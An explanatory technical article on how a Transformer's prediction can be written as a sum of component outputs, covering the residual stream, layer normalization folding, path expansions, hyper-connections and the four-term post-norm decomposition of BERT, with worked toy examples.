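# Decomposing a Transformer's prediction into component outputs and measuring each layer's contribution

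## How a Transformer produces a prediction

A Transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into vectors (lists of numbers), revises those vectors over many layers, and makes a prediction from the result. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use some version of it.

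Each part of a Transformer computes a vector and adds it to a running sum, so the final vector used to compute the prediction has one term per part. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use this sum to measure how much each part contributed to a prediction, such as one attention head in layer 20 or the last feed-forward block. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but interpreting the results is harder and depends on details of the architecture that are easy to overlook.

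Those details are easiest to see by following one run, or forward pass, of a decoder language model, the GPT type of Transformer. This type of model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it.

### Tokens and embeddings

The model first splits the input text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" would probably become five tokens, and the model would then predict the sixth.

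Next the model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a learned table with one vector, called an embedding, for every item in the vocabulary. Each embedding has 512 entries in the 2017 model of Vaswani and colleagues and 1,600 in the largest GPT-2. The 2017 model also adds a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence, to supply information about word order. The result is the input embedding, x^0. Each of the five positions now has its own vector, and the layers update all five in parallel.

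Nearly everything that follows uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (2, 0), the dot product is 6, the lengths are 5 and 2, and the cosine is 6/10 = 0.6. Stretching the second vector to (10, 0) raises the dot product to 30 but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

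### Attention and feed-forward blocks

Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Only attention moves information from one position to another. In the example, the model has to choose between "is" and "are" at the position of "cabinet", and the correct verb depends on "keys", three positions back.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run side by side. A head at the position of "cabinet" multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position up to and including its own by two further matrices, which gives a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with a key is the score of that position, and the head divides it by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. (Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would otherwise leave the next step with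 almost no gradient to learn from.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O:

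head output = W_O (α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + … + α_i v_i)

Here α_j is the weight on position j, v_j is the value vector from that position, and i is the position whose output the head is computing. Positions after i get no weight, because during training the model could otherwise use the token it has to predict.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides an attention head's computation into two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and how that affects its output. Only the first part contains the softmax, so once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

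Elhage and colleagues also justify treating each head as a separate component. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) describes joining the results of eight heads, each with 64 entries, into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one piece per head and show that the product equals the sum of the separate head outputs, where each head's output is its result multiplied by its piece of the matrix. The output of the attention block in layer l, written a^l, is therefore the sum of its heads' outputs, plus a constant bias vector in models that have one.

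The feed-forward block works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. In the original design its formula is

FFN(x) = max(0, x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

The first matrix expands the vector (from 512 entries to 2,048 in the 2017 model), the maximum sets negative entries to zero, and the second matrix returns the vector to its original size. Many later models use a smoother function in place of the maximum. The entries of the expanded vector are the block's neurons. Each neuron multiplies a fixed row of W_2, so the block's output is also a weighted sum of vectors. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) compare the rows of W_2 to the values in attention, except that the rows are learned parameters, while a head computes its values from each text. We write m^l for the output of the feed-forward block in layer l.

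### The residual stream

Neither block's output replaces the vector it started from. The model adds the two together, an arrangement known as a residual connection, which Kaiming He and colleagues proposed in 2015 for image recognition. Leaving normalization aside for the moment, layer l turns the vector x^(l−1) into

x^l = x^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

The feed-forward block reads the vector after a^l is added to it, so m^l depends on a^l. A block that outputs zeros leaves the vector unchanged.

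Elhage and colleagues named this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, with no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only through the stream. Each one reads from it by a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back by another linear map. They trace the design back through residual networks to highway networks and LSTMs, but note that the Transformer's stream is unusual in having no nonlinear functions applied to it. Even the residual networks used for images apply them to theirs. Dar and colleagues credit the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist with introducing this view and Elhage's group with popularizing it. Nostalgebraist's 2020 post applied GPT-2's output step to the vectors in its middle layers and found recognizable guesses at the next token.

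Components have to share the stream's dimensions, because far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observe that a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component removes it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads remove information by reading it and writing out its negative. A component may therefore add a large vector that a later one mostly cancels.

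### Layer normalization

Real models also rescale their vectors, to keep training stable. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the standard way of doing so. For a vector v with d entries,

LayerNorm(v) = γ ⊙ (v − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the entries of v, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that subtracting the mean did little of the useful work, and dropped it:

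RMSNorm(v) = γ ⊙ v/RMS(v), with RMS(v) = √((v_1² + … + v_d²)/d)

With a gain of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm turns (1, 2, 3) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). Doubling the vector to (2, 4, 6) changes neither result. If the entries of v already average zero, the two formulas give the same result. In the original RMSNorm experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows that in many widely used architectures the preceding linear layers can absorb LayerNorm's centering step, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the function the model computes.

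Where the normalization sits matters more for the residual stream than which formula it uses. The original Transformer is a post-norm model, and so is BERT, a 2018 model from Google that predicts masked words from the text on both sides. Post-norm models normalize the stream itself after every addition. Pre-norm models normalize only the copy that a block reads. With F for an attention or feed-forward block, the two updates are

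post-norm: x ← LayerNorm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: x ← x + F(LayerNorm(x))

A pre-norm model applies one more normalization after its last layer, just before the prediction. Until then, its stream is a running total, which *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) calls "a more explicit residual stream". In a post-norm model, each normalization rescales everything that earlier layers have added.

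The field moved to pre-norm because it made training easier, not to help interpretation. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that post-norm models have large gradients near the output at the start of training, so they need a warm-up stage in which the learning rate rises slowly from almost nothing. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-norm models did comparably well without warm-up. The paper's introduction mistakenly lists GPT-2 among the post-norm models. GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), normalizes the input of each block and adds a final normalization at the end, as do most later language models.

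Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, describe a growing family of frontier models that replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams at each position. Learned gates set how much a block reads from each stream and how much of its output each stream receives. Some versions also mix the streams between blocks. In tests on models with 15 billion parameters, an ordinary residual stream averaged 52.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for constrained mixing and 55.4 for no mixing. Unconstrained mixing scored 56.2, but it risks amplifying or shrinking the signal over many layers. *GHC* (2026) reports that several recent language models have adopted the version without mixing because it performs comparably and is more efficient. Without mixing, each stream is still a running sum of block outputs multiplied by their gates, which makes a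 prediction easier to decompose.

### Logits and probabilities

After the last layer the model has a finished vector at the position of "cabinet". Call it the final representation, e, taken here after the final normalization. To turn it into a prediction the model uses an unembedding matrix, which holds one unembedding vector u_w for every token w in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, its raw score:

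logit of w = u_w · e

A softmax, the same function that an attention head applies to its scores, converts the logits into a probability for each token. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. If the logit of "are" is 2 higher than that of "is", then "are" is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

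The original Transformer and GPT-2 use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Dar and colleagues note that BERT passes the final representation through a small nonlinear network before the last matrix, so a BERT logit is not a plain dot product with e.

Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which embeds the last token and immediately unembeds it. Its prediction depends only on the word "cabinet", so at best it can estimate how often each token follows that word. Full-sized models also have this direct path from embedding to unembedding, and it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", but it carries no information about "keys". For that, the model depends on what its heads and feed-forward blocks add to the stream. Some of those additions raise the logit of "are", some lower it, and some mainly change what later blocks compute. Since the prediction is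 computed from the sum of the embedding and these additions, we can ask how much each term contributes to it.

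## Writing the final representation as a sum of component outputs

A pre-norm Transformer only adds to its residual stream, so the final vector e equals the input embedding plus everything the blocks added. Here e stands for x^L, the residual stream after the last layer and before the final normalization.

### Unrolling the layers

The first layer turns the input embedding into

x^1 = x^0 + a^1 + m^1

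The second layer adds its own two outputs to x^1. Substituting for x^1 gives

x^2 = x^1 + a^2 + m^2 = x^0 + a^1 + m^1 + a^2 + m^2

Every further layer adds two more terms, and after L layers

e = x^L = x^0 + (a^1 + a^2 + … + a^L) + (m^1 + m^2 + … + m^L)

This derivation does not depend on what happens inside a block. Normalizing the copy that a block reads changes the value of a^l or m^l, but not the vector to which the model adds them. The same argument works at any earlier layer, and every token position has its own sum. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) starts from this identity to explain the predictions of GPT-2 and similar models. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the sum has 25 terms.

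### A toy model

A model with two layers and two-dimensional vectors is small enough to check by hand:

| Term | Vector added | Residual stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| x^0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a^1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| m^1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| a^2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| m^2 | (2, 2) | (3, 4) |

So e = (3, 4), a vector of length 5.

Simple weights produce these numbers. The toy model has one token position and no normalization, so each attention block multiplies its input vector by a matrix. The first attention block turns (p, q) into (0, p), and the second turns (p, q) into (−q/2, 0). Each feed-forward block has one neuron, which computes max(0, p + q − 1) and multiplies the result by the output vector (1, 1).

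If we group the terms by layer, a^1 + m^1 and a^2 + m^2 both equal (1, 2). But the components within the two layers differ. In layer 1, both blocks push the stream toward e. In layer 2, the attention block removes the (1, 0) that the embedding supplied, and the feed-forward block more than makes up for it. We could also group the terms by type, which gives (−1, 1) for attention, (3, 3) for the feed-forward blocks and (1, 0) for the embedding. Either way, the total is (3, 4). A claim such as "layers 1 and 2 contribute equally" is therefore specific to one grouping and may fail for the components inside it.

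### Heads, source positions and neurons

The terms themselves are sums, so we can split them further: an attention block's output by head, and each head's output by the position it draws on. Let y_j be the normalized copy of the residual stream at position j. With v_j = W_V y_j as the value and α_ij as the attention weight, the head's output at position i is

head output = Σ_j α_ij W_O W_V y_j = Σ_j α_ij W_OV y_j

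*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats the product of the value and output matrices as one matrix, W_OV, because the model uses the value vector only as input to the output matrix. In "The keys to the cabinet", the output of an attention head at "cabinet" includes one term for "keys", and that term may carry most of the head's influence on the choice between "is" and "are". However, the term is computed from the vector at the position of "keys", which by the middle layers also holds information from other words.

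We must also choose how to assign the biases. Ferrando et al. (2023) give each source position a share of the value bias in proportion to its attention weight, and keep the bias of the output matrix as a separate term not assigned to any position.

For a feed-forward block the natural pieces are neurons. If n_u is the activation of neuron u and w_u is its row of the second weight matrix, then, apart from a bias,

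m^l = Σ_u n_u w_u

In the toy model m^2 is one neuron with activation 2 and output vector (1, 1).

The number of terms grows quickly as components are split further. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons in each layer. Splitting attention into heads raises the count from 25 to 157, and splitting the feed-forward blocks into neurons raises it to 37,009. At the last token of a five-token prompt, also splitting each head by source position raises it to 37,585.

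Splitting a head's output further, by the individual entries of its value vectors, would give arbitrary pieces. When a network multiplies by one matrix and then another with no nonlinear function in between, as a head does with W_V and W_O, we can rotate the intermediate vector and build the reverse rotation into the second matrix. The intermediate entries change, but the output stays the same. Ferrando and colleagues' *Primer* uses this argument to explain why neurons are different. Single neurons are more likely to mean something on their own because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which fixes the axes.

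### Exact, but computed in order

The identity is exact up to rounding error. It also holds for a network with random weights, so a large term does not prove that a component has learned anything.

The model computes each term from the terms before it. In the toy, m^1 equals (1, 1) only because the attention block had already written (0, 1). If the neuron had read the embedding (1, 0) alone, its activation would have been max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The blocks of layer 2 would then have output zeros as well, and the model would have ended at (1, 0). By contrast, subtracting a^1 from the finished sum gives (3, 3). The decomposition describes what the components wrote during one forward pass, and a different pass has different terms.

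### From components to paths

If later terms depend on earlier ones, one might split them again by where their input came from. This gives a sum over paths, where a path is a route from the input to the output that passes through some blocks and skips the others.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed this view for image-recognition networks. Take an input y_0 and three residual modules f_1, f_2 and f_3, and write y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) and y_2 = y_1 + f_2(y_1) for the results after the first two. The output is then

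y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_1) + f_3(y_2)

Data can pass through each module or go around it, so n modules give 2^n paths. Veit and colleagues suggested that these paths behave somewhat like an ensemble, a set of separate networks whose outputs are combined.

They tested the idea by damaging trained networks. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 modules, deleting any one module had no noticeable effect on accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, except at the few modules that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older design without residual connections, brought accuracy down to chance. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more modules or shuffled their order. With 10 modules gone, it was about 0.2. (The paper puts the surviving paths at roughly a millionth of the original number, but 2^44 out of 2^54 is about a thousandth.)

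These results show that the networks tolerate damage, but it is less clear whether they show that the networks act as ensembles. Each of the 54 modules may change the stream so little that the later ones still work without it, and that would produce the same smooth curves.

Counting the paths is also a problem, because the formula for y_3 has eight paths but only four terms. The last term is a single nonlinear function applied to a sum, and we can't in general divide its output among the parts of that sum. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that unrolling a real residual network gives a number of terms that grows linearly with depth, and that only a network with linear blocks expands exactly into 2^L paths.

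Gradients, the derivatives used in training, are an exception. The derivative of block l's update is I + J_l, where I is the identity matrix and J_l is the derivative of the block's function. The chain rule multiplies these factors, and for two blocks

(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1

That sum over four paths is exact, whatever the blocks compute. Veit and colleagues found that more than 95% of the paths in the 54-module network go through 19 to 35 modules. But the gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the path's length, and paths through more than about 20 modules contribute almost nothing to training.

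### Attention-only models and virtual heads

For the prediction itself, an exact path sum is available in one useful case: a model with no feed-forward blocks and no normalization, once we hold its attention weights fixed, so that each head is a linear map. Take two layers with one head each and a single token position, and write W_1 and W_2 for the two value-output matrices:

e = x^0 + W_1 x^0 + W_2 (x^0 + W_1 x^0)

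 = x^0 + W_1 x^0 + W_2 x^0 + W_2 W_1 x^0

The sum over components has three terms, and the sum over paths has four, because the second head's output splits into W_2 x^0 and W_2 W_1 x^0. Elhage and colleagues call the pair of heads that produces the last term a virtual attention head, whose matrix W_2 W_1 is the product of the two heads' matrices.

With more positions, the attention weights multiply too. If the second head works at position i, its input from position j includes what the first head brought there from position k, and the total passing from k to i is

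(Σ_j α²_ij α¹_jk) W_2 W_1 x^0_k

where the superscripts number the layers. So the virtual head has an attention pattern of its own: it attends from i to k to the extent that the second head attends to positions from which the first head attended to k.

Suppose we remove the feed-forward blocks from the toy model. The embedding contributes (1, 0) and the first head contributes (0, 1), so the second head now reads (1, 1) and writes (−1/2, 0). Applied to the embedding alone, the second head would write (0, 0), so its whole output comes through the virtual head. The sum over components includes this output but doesn't show that it depended entirely on the first head.

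A model with two layers of 12 heads each has 25 component terms, counting the embedding, and 169 paths, most of which may be negligible. To estimate roughly which pairs of heads matter, Elhage and colleagues compare the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the product W_2 W_1 with the norms of W_2 and W_1 separately. This ratio depends only on the weights, so it can flag a pair that the model never uses on actual text.

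Holding the attention weights fixed also obscures how earlier heads affect where later heads attend. An earlier head can change a later head's queries and keys, effects that Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition and K-composition. In the path sum, these effects appear only through the attention weights α.

### Why feed-forward blocks stop the expansion

When we restore the toy's feed-forward blocks, we can still apply the second attention block separately to each part of x^1 = x^0 + a^1 + m^1, because the block is linear. It maps x^0 to (0, 0), a^1 to (−1/2, 0) and m^1 to (−1/2, 0), which add up to a^2. Half of a^2 therefore comes from the first head and half from the first feed-forward block.

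The decomposition fails one step further back, when we try to divide the first feed-forward block's output between the parts of its input. That input is (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) from the embedding and (0, 1) from the head. The block's neuron gives 0 for either part alone and 1 for their sum. The output (1, 1) therefore comes from the two parts together, and any rule for dividing it between them, such as half and half, is the analyst's choice.

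Chen and colleagues offer a systematic way of making that choice. A jet is a truncated Taylor series, a polynomial that approximates a function near some chosen point, called the center. To split f(s + t), they take the polynomial for f around s and the one around t, evaluate both at s + t, and combine them with weights w_1 and w_2 that add up to 1. At order zero each polynomial is a constant, so

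f(s + t) = w_1 f(s) + w_2 f(t) + remainder

The remainder is the term that makes the two sides equal. Applying this step to each block, and then to the final normalization and unembedding, rewrites the network as a sum of up to 2^L input-to-output paths plus one overall remainder. For a linear network, the method recovers the exact path sum.

For the toy's first feed-forward block, the order-zero expansion leaves all of (1, 1) in the remainder, because f(s) and f(t) are both zero. Higher orders need derivatives, but both centers are at the kink of the maximum function, where it has no derivative. Chen and colleagues assume smooth functions. The expansion is more accurate in real models. Chen and colleagues chose weights that minimize the remainder and averaged over 100 sentences. The logits of their expansions had cosines close to 1 with the true logits in several GPT models, although the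 fit varied with the family and size of the model.

A path that skips every attention block depends only on the current token, so one can evaluate it on every token in the vocabulary, without any text, and tabulate which next tokens it promotes after each one. In OLMo-7B, an open language model, Chen and colleagues found a path through one feed-forward block that promotes the suffix "-ing". They also assigned roles to several heads in the first layer, such as completing "into account". When they removed components, the relevant logits always fell, but for the "into account" head the drop was only 0.0001, which is hard to tell from no effect.

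Adding terms to the polynomial doesn't solve the problem, because the remainder need not vanish as the order grows. The expansion also depends on the chosen centers and weights. Chen and colleagues therefore describe it as a way to rewrite the computation for study, and say that the size of the remainder has to be measured for each model. The sum over components is coarser, but it requires no such choices and leaves no remainder.

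### Normalized outputs and parallel blocks

Not every current model adds raw block outputs to a single stream. In most cases a sum still exists, but with different terms.

Some models normalize a block's output before adding it. Google's Gemma 2 does so in addition to normalizing the input. With F for the block,

x ← x + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(x)))

The stream is still a plain running sum, and each term is the normalized output, because that is what the model adds. Using the raw output instead can be very misleading. For example, with a gain of 1, RMSNorm turns the toy's m^1 = (1, 1) and m^2 = (2, 2) into the same vector, (1, 1). Such a term can be split by head by dividing each head's output by the root mean square of the whole block's output and multiplying by the gain. Normalizing each head separately would give vectors that don't add up to the block's normalized output.

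Parallel models, such as GPT-J and Google's PaLM, compute the attention and feed-forward blocks of a layer from the same input and add both results at once. The formula for e doesn't change. The only difference is that m^l no longer depends on a^l. If the blocks were linear, each layer would have three routes (through attention, through the feed-forward block, or around both) instead of four.

### Gates and multiple streams

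In other designs the model multiplies the stream, the new output or both by learned weights. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, write the general form as

h_l = α_l h_(l−1) + β_l f_(l−1)(h_(l−1))

An ordinary residual connection sets both α, the weight on the incoming vector, and β, the weight on the component's output, to 1. Highway networks, an earlier design, use a gate g between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector, with β = g and α = 1 − g. In the unrolled sum, each component output is multiplied by its own β and every later α. An early component's output is scaled by many of these factors, so its original length may be a poor guide to how much of it remains at the end.

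Hyper-connections, the family of designs with several parallel streams, replace α with a matrix. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, give the update. Stack the n streams as the rows of a matrix X, number the blocks k = 1 to K, and let c_k be the output of block k. Then

X_k = H_k X_(k−1) + p_k c_k

where H_k is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams and p_k is a column of n weights, one for each stream to which the block writes. Unrolling gives

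X_K = H_K … H_1 X_0 + Σ_k H_K … H_(k+1) p_k c_k

The matrices only combine whole streams and don't mix the entries within a vector. If the model forms its final vector by adding up the streams with weights r, then block k's term in the sum is its output c_k multiplied by a single number, r H_K … H_(k+1) p_k. The weights depend partly on the input, so one has to record them during the forward pass.

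The number can be enormous. In a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained hyper-connections, Xie and colleagues found that the combined mixing matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000. They attributed the model's unstable training to this. Their manifold-constrained version forces each H_k to have non-negative entries, with every row and every column adding up to 1. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6. (It would be exactly 1, but the procedure that enforces the constraint stops after 20 rounds.)

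The constraint also simplifies decomposition. Because every column adds up to 1, mixing doesn't change the average of the streams. If the model averages its streams at the end, we can ignore all the mixing after a block, and the block's coefficient is the average of its write weights. *go-mHC* (2026) notes that hyper-connections start with identical copies of the embedding in every stream. The embedding's coefficient is therefore 1. Both results are approximate in practice, and we need the full product if the model reads its streams with unequal weights.

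### Attention over depth

The Kimi Team, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made a more radical change. In their design a block doesn't read a running sum. It reads a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier block outputs, with weights it computes afresh for each token:

input to block l = Σ_i α_(i→l) v_i

Here v_0 is the embedding and v_i is the output of block i. Each block has a learned query vector. A softmax turns the query's dot products with the normalized v_i into weights, as in ordinary attention, except that the sum runs over depth instead of token positions. Normalizing the v_i keeps a block from getting a large weight merely because its outputs are large.

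The model forms its final vector in the same way, so the correct term for a component is its output times its weight in that last average. If all the weights were equal, the five terms in the toy example would each get 1/5, and e would be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (3, 4). But each block's input has its own set of weights, so a component may have a weight near zero in the final average and a large one in the input of a later block. Later blocks therefore no longer share a single residual stream.

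This holds if the weights apply to individual outputs. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) treats the choice of source vectors as an open design question. If a model averaged running sums instead, a component's output would appear in every running sum formed after it, so its coefficient would be the total weight on those sums.

Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the Kimi Team also propose a version that groups consecutive layers. The model adds outputs as usual within each group and applies the learned weights only to the group totals and the embedding, so all components in a group share one coefficient in the final average. In their tests, about eight groups recovered most of the benefit, and the grouped version reached the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter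 model that uses groups of four Transformer layers.

Both designs are now in large released models. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, DeepSeek V4 uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses attention over depth. Checking the individual checkpoint is worthwhile, because Raschka's two accounts of Kimi Linear, a smaller Moonshot model, differ. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes attention residuals as already part of Kimi Linear, but *Attention Residuals*, Raschka's explainer on the method, reports that the released checkpoint uses ordinary residual addition and that Moonshot tested the new connections in a separate experiment. The plain sum with all coefficients equal to 1 is therefore correct for the released checkpoint.

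## Layer normalization, biases and the four-term decomposition

The sum derived so far gives e = x^L, but a pre-norm model normalizes that vector before computing logits. This seems to break the decomposition, because normalizing a sum is different from adding up normalized terms. With a gain of 1, RMSNorm turns the toy model's e = (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13). Normalizing the five terms separately and adding the results gives about (2, 3.41), which points in a different direction.

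Layer normalization is nonlinear only because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. We know that number after the forward pass, so we can divide each term by it.

### Normalizing term by term

Write r for the root mean square of e. With the sum running over all the terms t of e,

RMSNorm(e) = γ ⊙ e/r = Σ_t γ ⊙ t/r

In the toy model, r is 5/√2, or about 3.54. Dividing the five terms by r gives (0.28, 0), (0, 0.28), (0.28, 0.28), (−0.28, 0) and (0.57, 0.57), which add up to (0.85, 1.13).

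LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so we can center each term separately:

LayerNorm(e) = Σ_t γ ⊙ (t − μ(t))/σ + β

Here μ(t) is the mean of the entries of t, while σ is still the standard deviation of the whole vector e. The normalization's bias β becomes one more term in the sum. The normalizations inside the layers don't need to be split up this way, because in a pre-norm model they change only the blocks' inputs.

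Researchers call this freezing the scale. It turns LayerNorm into an affine map: multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector. Ferrando and colleagues credit Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) with this observation, and their primer writes the matrix as a product of two, one that subtracts the mean and one that applies the gains, all divided by σ. (The primer puts the two factors in the order that suits column vectors, although it writes its vectors as rows.)

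### Folding the gains into the weights

Everything in LayerNorm except the division works the same way for every text, so we can build it into the weights that come next. After the final normalization, those weights are the unembedding vectors. The logit of token w becomes

logit of w = (û_w · e)/σ + β · u_w

The folded vector û_w is u_w multiplied entry by entry by the gain γ, with the mean of the result then subtracted from every entry. The last term doesn't depend on the text. It raises or lowers each token's score by an amount fixed for that token.

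Folding matters because the gains affect how strongly a component's output promotes a token. Suppose the toy's final RMSNorm had a gain of (1, 2). A token with the unembedding vector (0, 0.5) would then have the folded vector (0, 1), and anything written to the second coordinate would change its logit twice as much. Comparing raw component outputs with the original unembedding vector would miss this doubling. In GPT-2, we have to fold the gains into a copy of the unembedding matrix because the model uses the same matrix to embed its input.

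The folded and unfolded models compute the same function, but checking this requires sufficient numerical precision. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a large discrepancy appeared after folding because 16-bit arithmetic rounded the two versions differently.

### Two post-norm sublayers

In a post-norm model such as BERT, every later normalization rescales what a block added to the residual stream. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) worked out what remains of each addition in the final output.

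Start with one layer, which has two sublayers: attention followed by a normalization, then a feed-forward block followed by another. Write a for the attention output without its constant bias, b_a for that bias, and m and b_m for the same two parts of the feed-forward output. The k-th normalization has gain γ_k and bias β_k, and in this forward pass it subtracts the mean μ_k and divides by σ_k. The first sublayer gives

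x′ = γ_1 ⊙ (x^0 + a + b_a − μ_1)/σ_1 + β_1

and the second gives

e = γ_2 ⊙ (x′ + m + b_m − μ_2)/σ_2 + β_2

From here on, e is the vector after the last normalization, which is what BERT outputs. Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting the pieces gives e = i + h + f + c, where

i = (γ_1 ⊙ γ_2)/(σ_1 σ_2) ⊙ x^0

h = (γ_1 ⊙ γ_2)/(σ_1 σ_2) ⊙ a

f = γ_2/σ_2 ⊙ m

c = (γ_1 ⊙ γ_2)/(σ_1 σ_2) ⊙ (b_a − μ_1) + γ_2/σ_2 ⊙ (β_1 + b_m − μ_2) + β_2

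The input and the attention output pass through both normalizations, so both gains multiply them and both scales divide them. The feed-forward output passes through only the second normalization. The term c contains the biases and the subtracted means.

We can check the decomposition on the first layer of the toy model by putting an RMSNorm with a gain of 1 after each block. The embedding (1, 0) plus the attention output (0, 1) is (1, 1), whose root mean square is 1, so the first normalization changes nothing. The feed-forward block then adds (1, 1), and the second normalization divides the total, (2, 2), by 2. The result, e = (1, 1), is the sum of i = (0.5, 0), h = (0, 0.5) and f = (0.5, 0.5). There is no c because this version has no biases and RMSNorm subtracts no mean.

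### The general formula

Every further layer applies two more normalizations to the existing terms and adds new ones. For a model with L layers, number the normalizations from 1 to 2L, so that normalization 2l − 1 follows the attention block of layer l and normalization 2l follows its feed-forward block. Define the accumulated factor

G_k = (γ_k ⊙ γ_(k+1) ⊙ … ⊙ γ_2L)/(σ_k σ_(k+1) … σ_2L)

which is everything that happens to a vector between the k-th normalization and the output. After the last normalization nothing more happens, so G_(2L+1) is a vector of ones. With a^l and m^l again standing for outputs without their biases,

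i = G_1 ⊙ x^0

h = Σ_l G_(2l−1) ⊙ a^l

f = Σ_l G_2l ⊙ m^l

c = Σ_k (G_(k+1) ⊙ β_k − μ_k G_k) + Σ_l (G_(2l−1) ⊙ b_a^l + G_2l ⊙ b_m^l)

BERT also normalizes the embedding before the first layer, and Mickus and colleagues count this step as normalization 0. In 12-layer BERT, the embedding therefore passes through 25 normalizations, while the output of the last feed-forward block passes through one. How much an early term shrinks depends on both the gains and the scales, and a normalization whose scale is smaller than its gain makes the term larger.

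The formula gives separate vectors for each layer before summing them, and h can be split further by head and source position, as in a pre-norm model.

### What the bias term contains

The term c includes the biases of the normalizations and the output biases of the attention and feed-forward blocks. It also includes the biases of the value vectors. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a weighted average of value vectors that all contain the same bias contains that bias exactly once, wherever the head attends.

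Including the mean shifts in c is a less obvious choice. Each μ_k is the mean of a vector that contains the embedding and the block outputs, so μ_k, and therefore c, changes with the text. Putting the means in c can also make a block look active when it has no effect. Suppose an attention block in a model with three-dimensional vectors outputs (2, 2, 2). The next LayerNorm removes this output, since adding the same amount to every entry changes only the mean. But the four-term formula still puts a multiple of γ ⊙ (2, 2, 2) in h and the opposite vector in c. If we centered each term separately, as we did for the pre-norm model, the block would contribute zero to both. Comparisons between decompositions of the same model should therefore check which convention each one uses.

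The term c varies only within narrow limits, because the gains and biases are fixed after training and the text affects only the numbers that multiply them. Mickus and colleagues show that c in BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, can be expressed using at most 50 fixed vectors. Even so, c makes up as much as 23% of BERT's output by their importance score.

### How exact the four terms are

Mickus and colleagues compared the sum of the four terms with BERT's actual output vectors and found that the entries agreed to within about 10^−7, which is roughly the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the terms are separate causes of the output.

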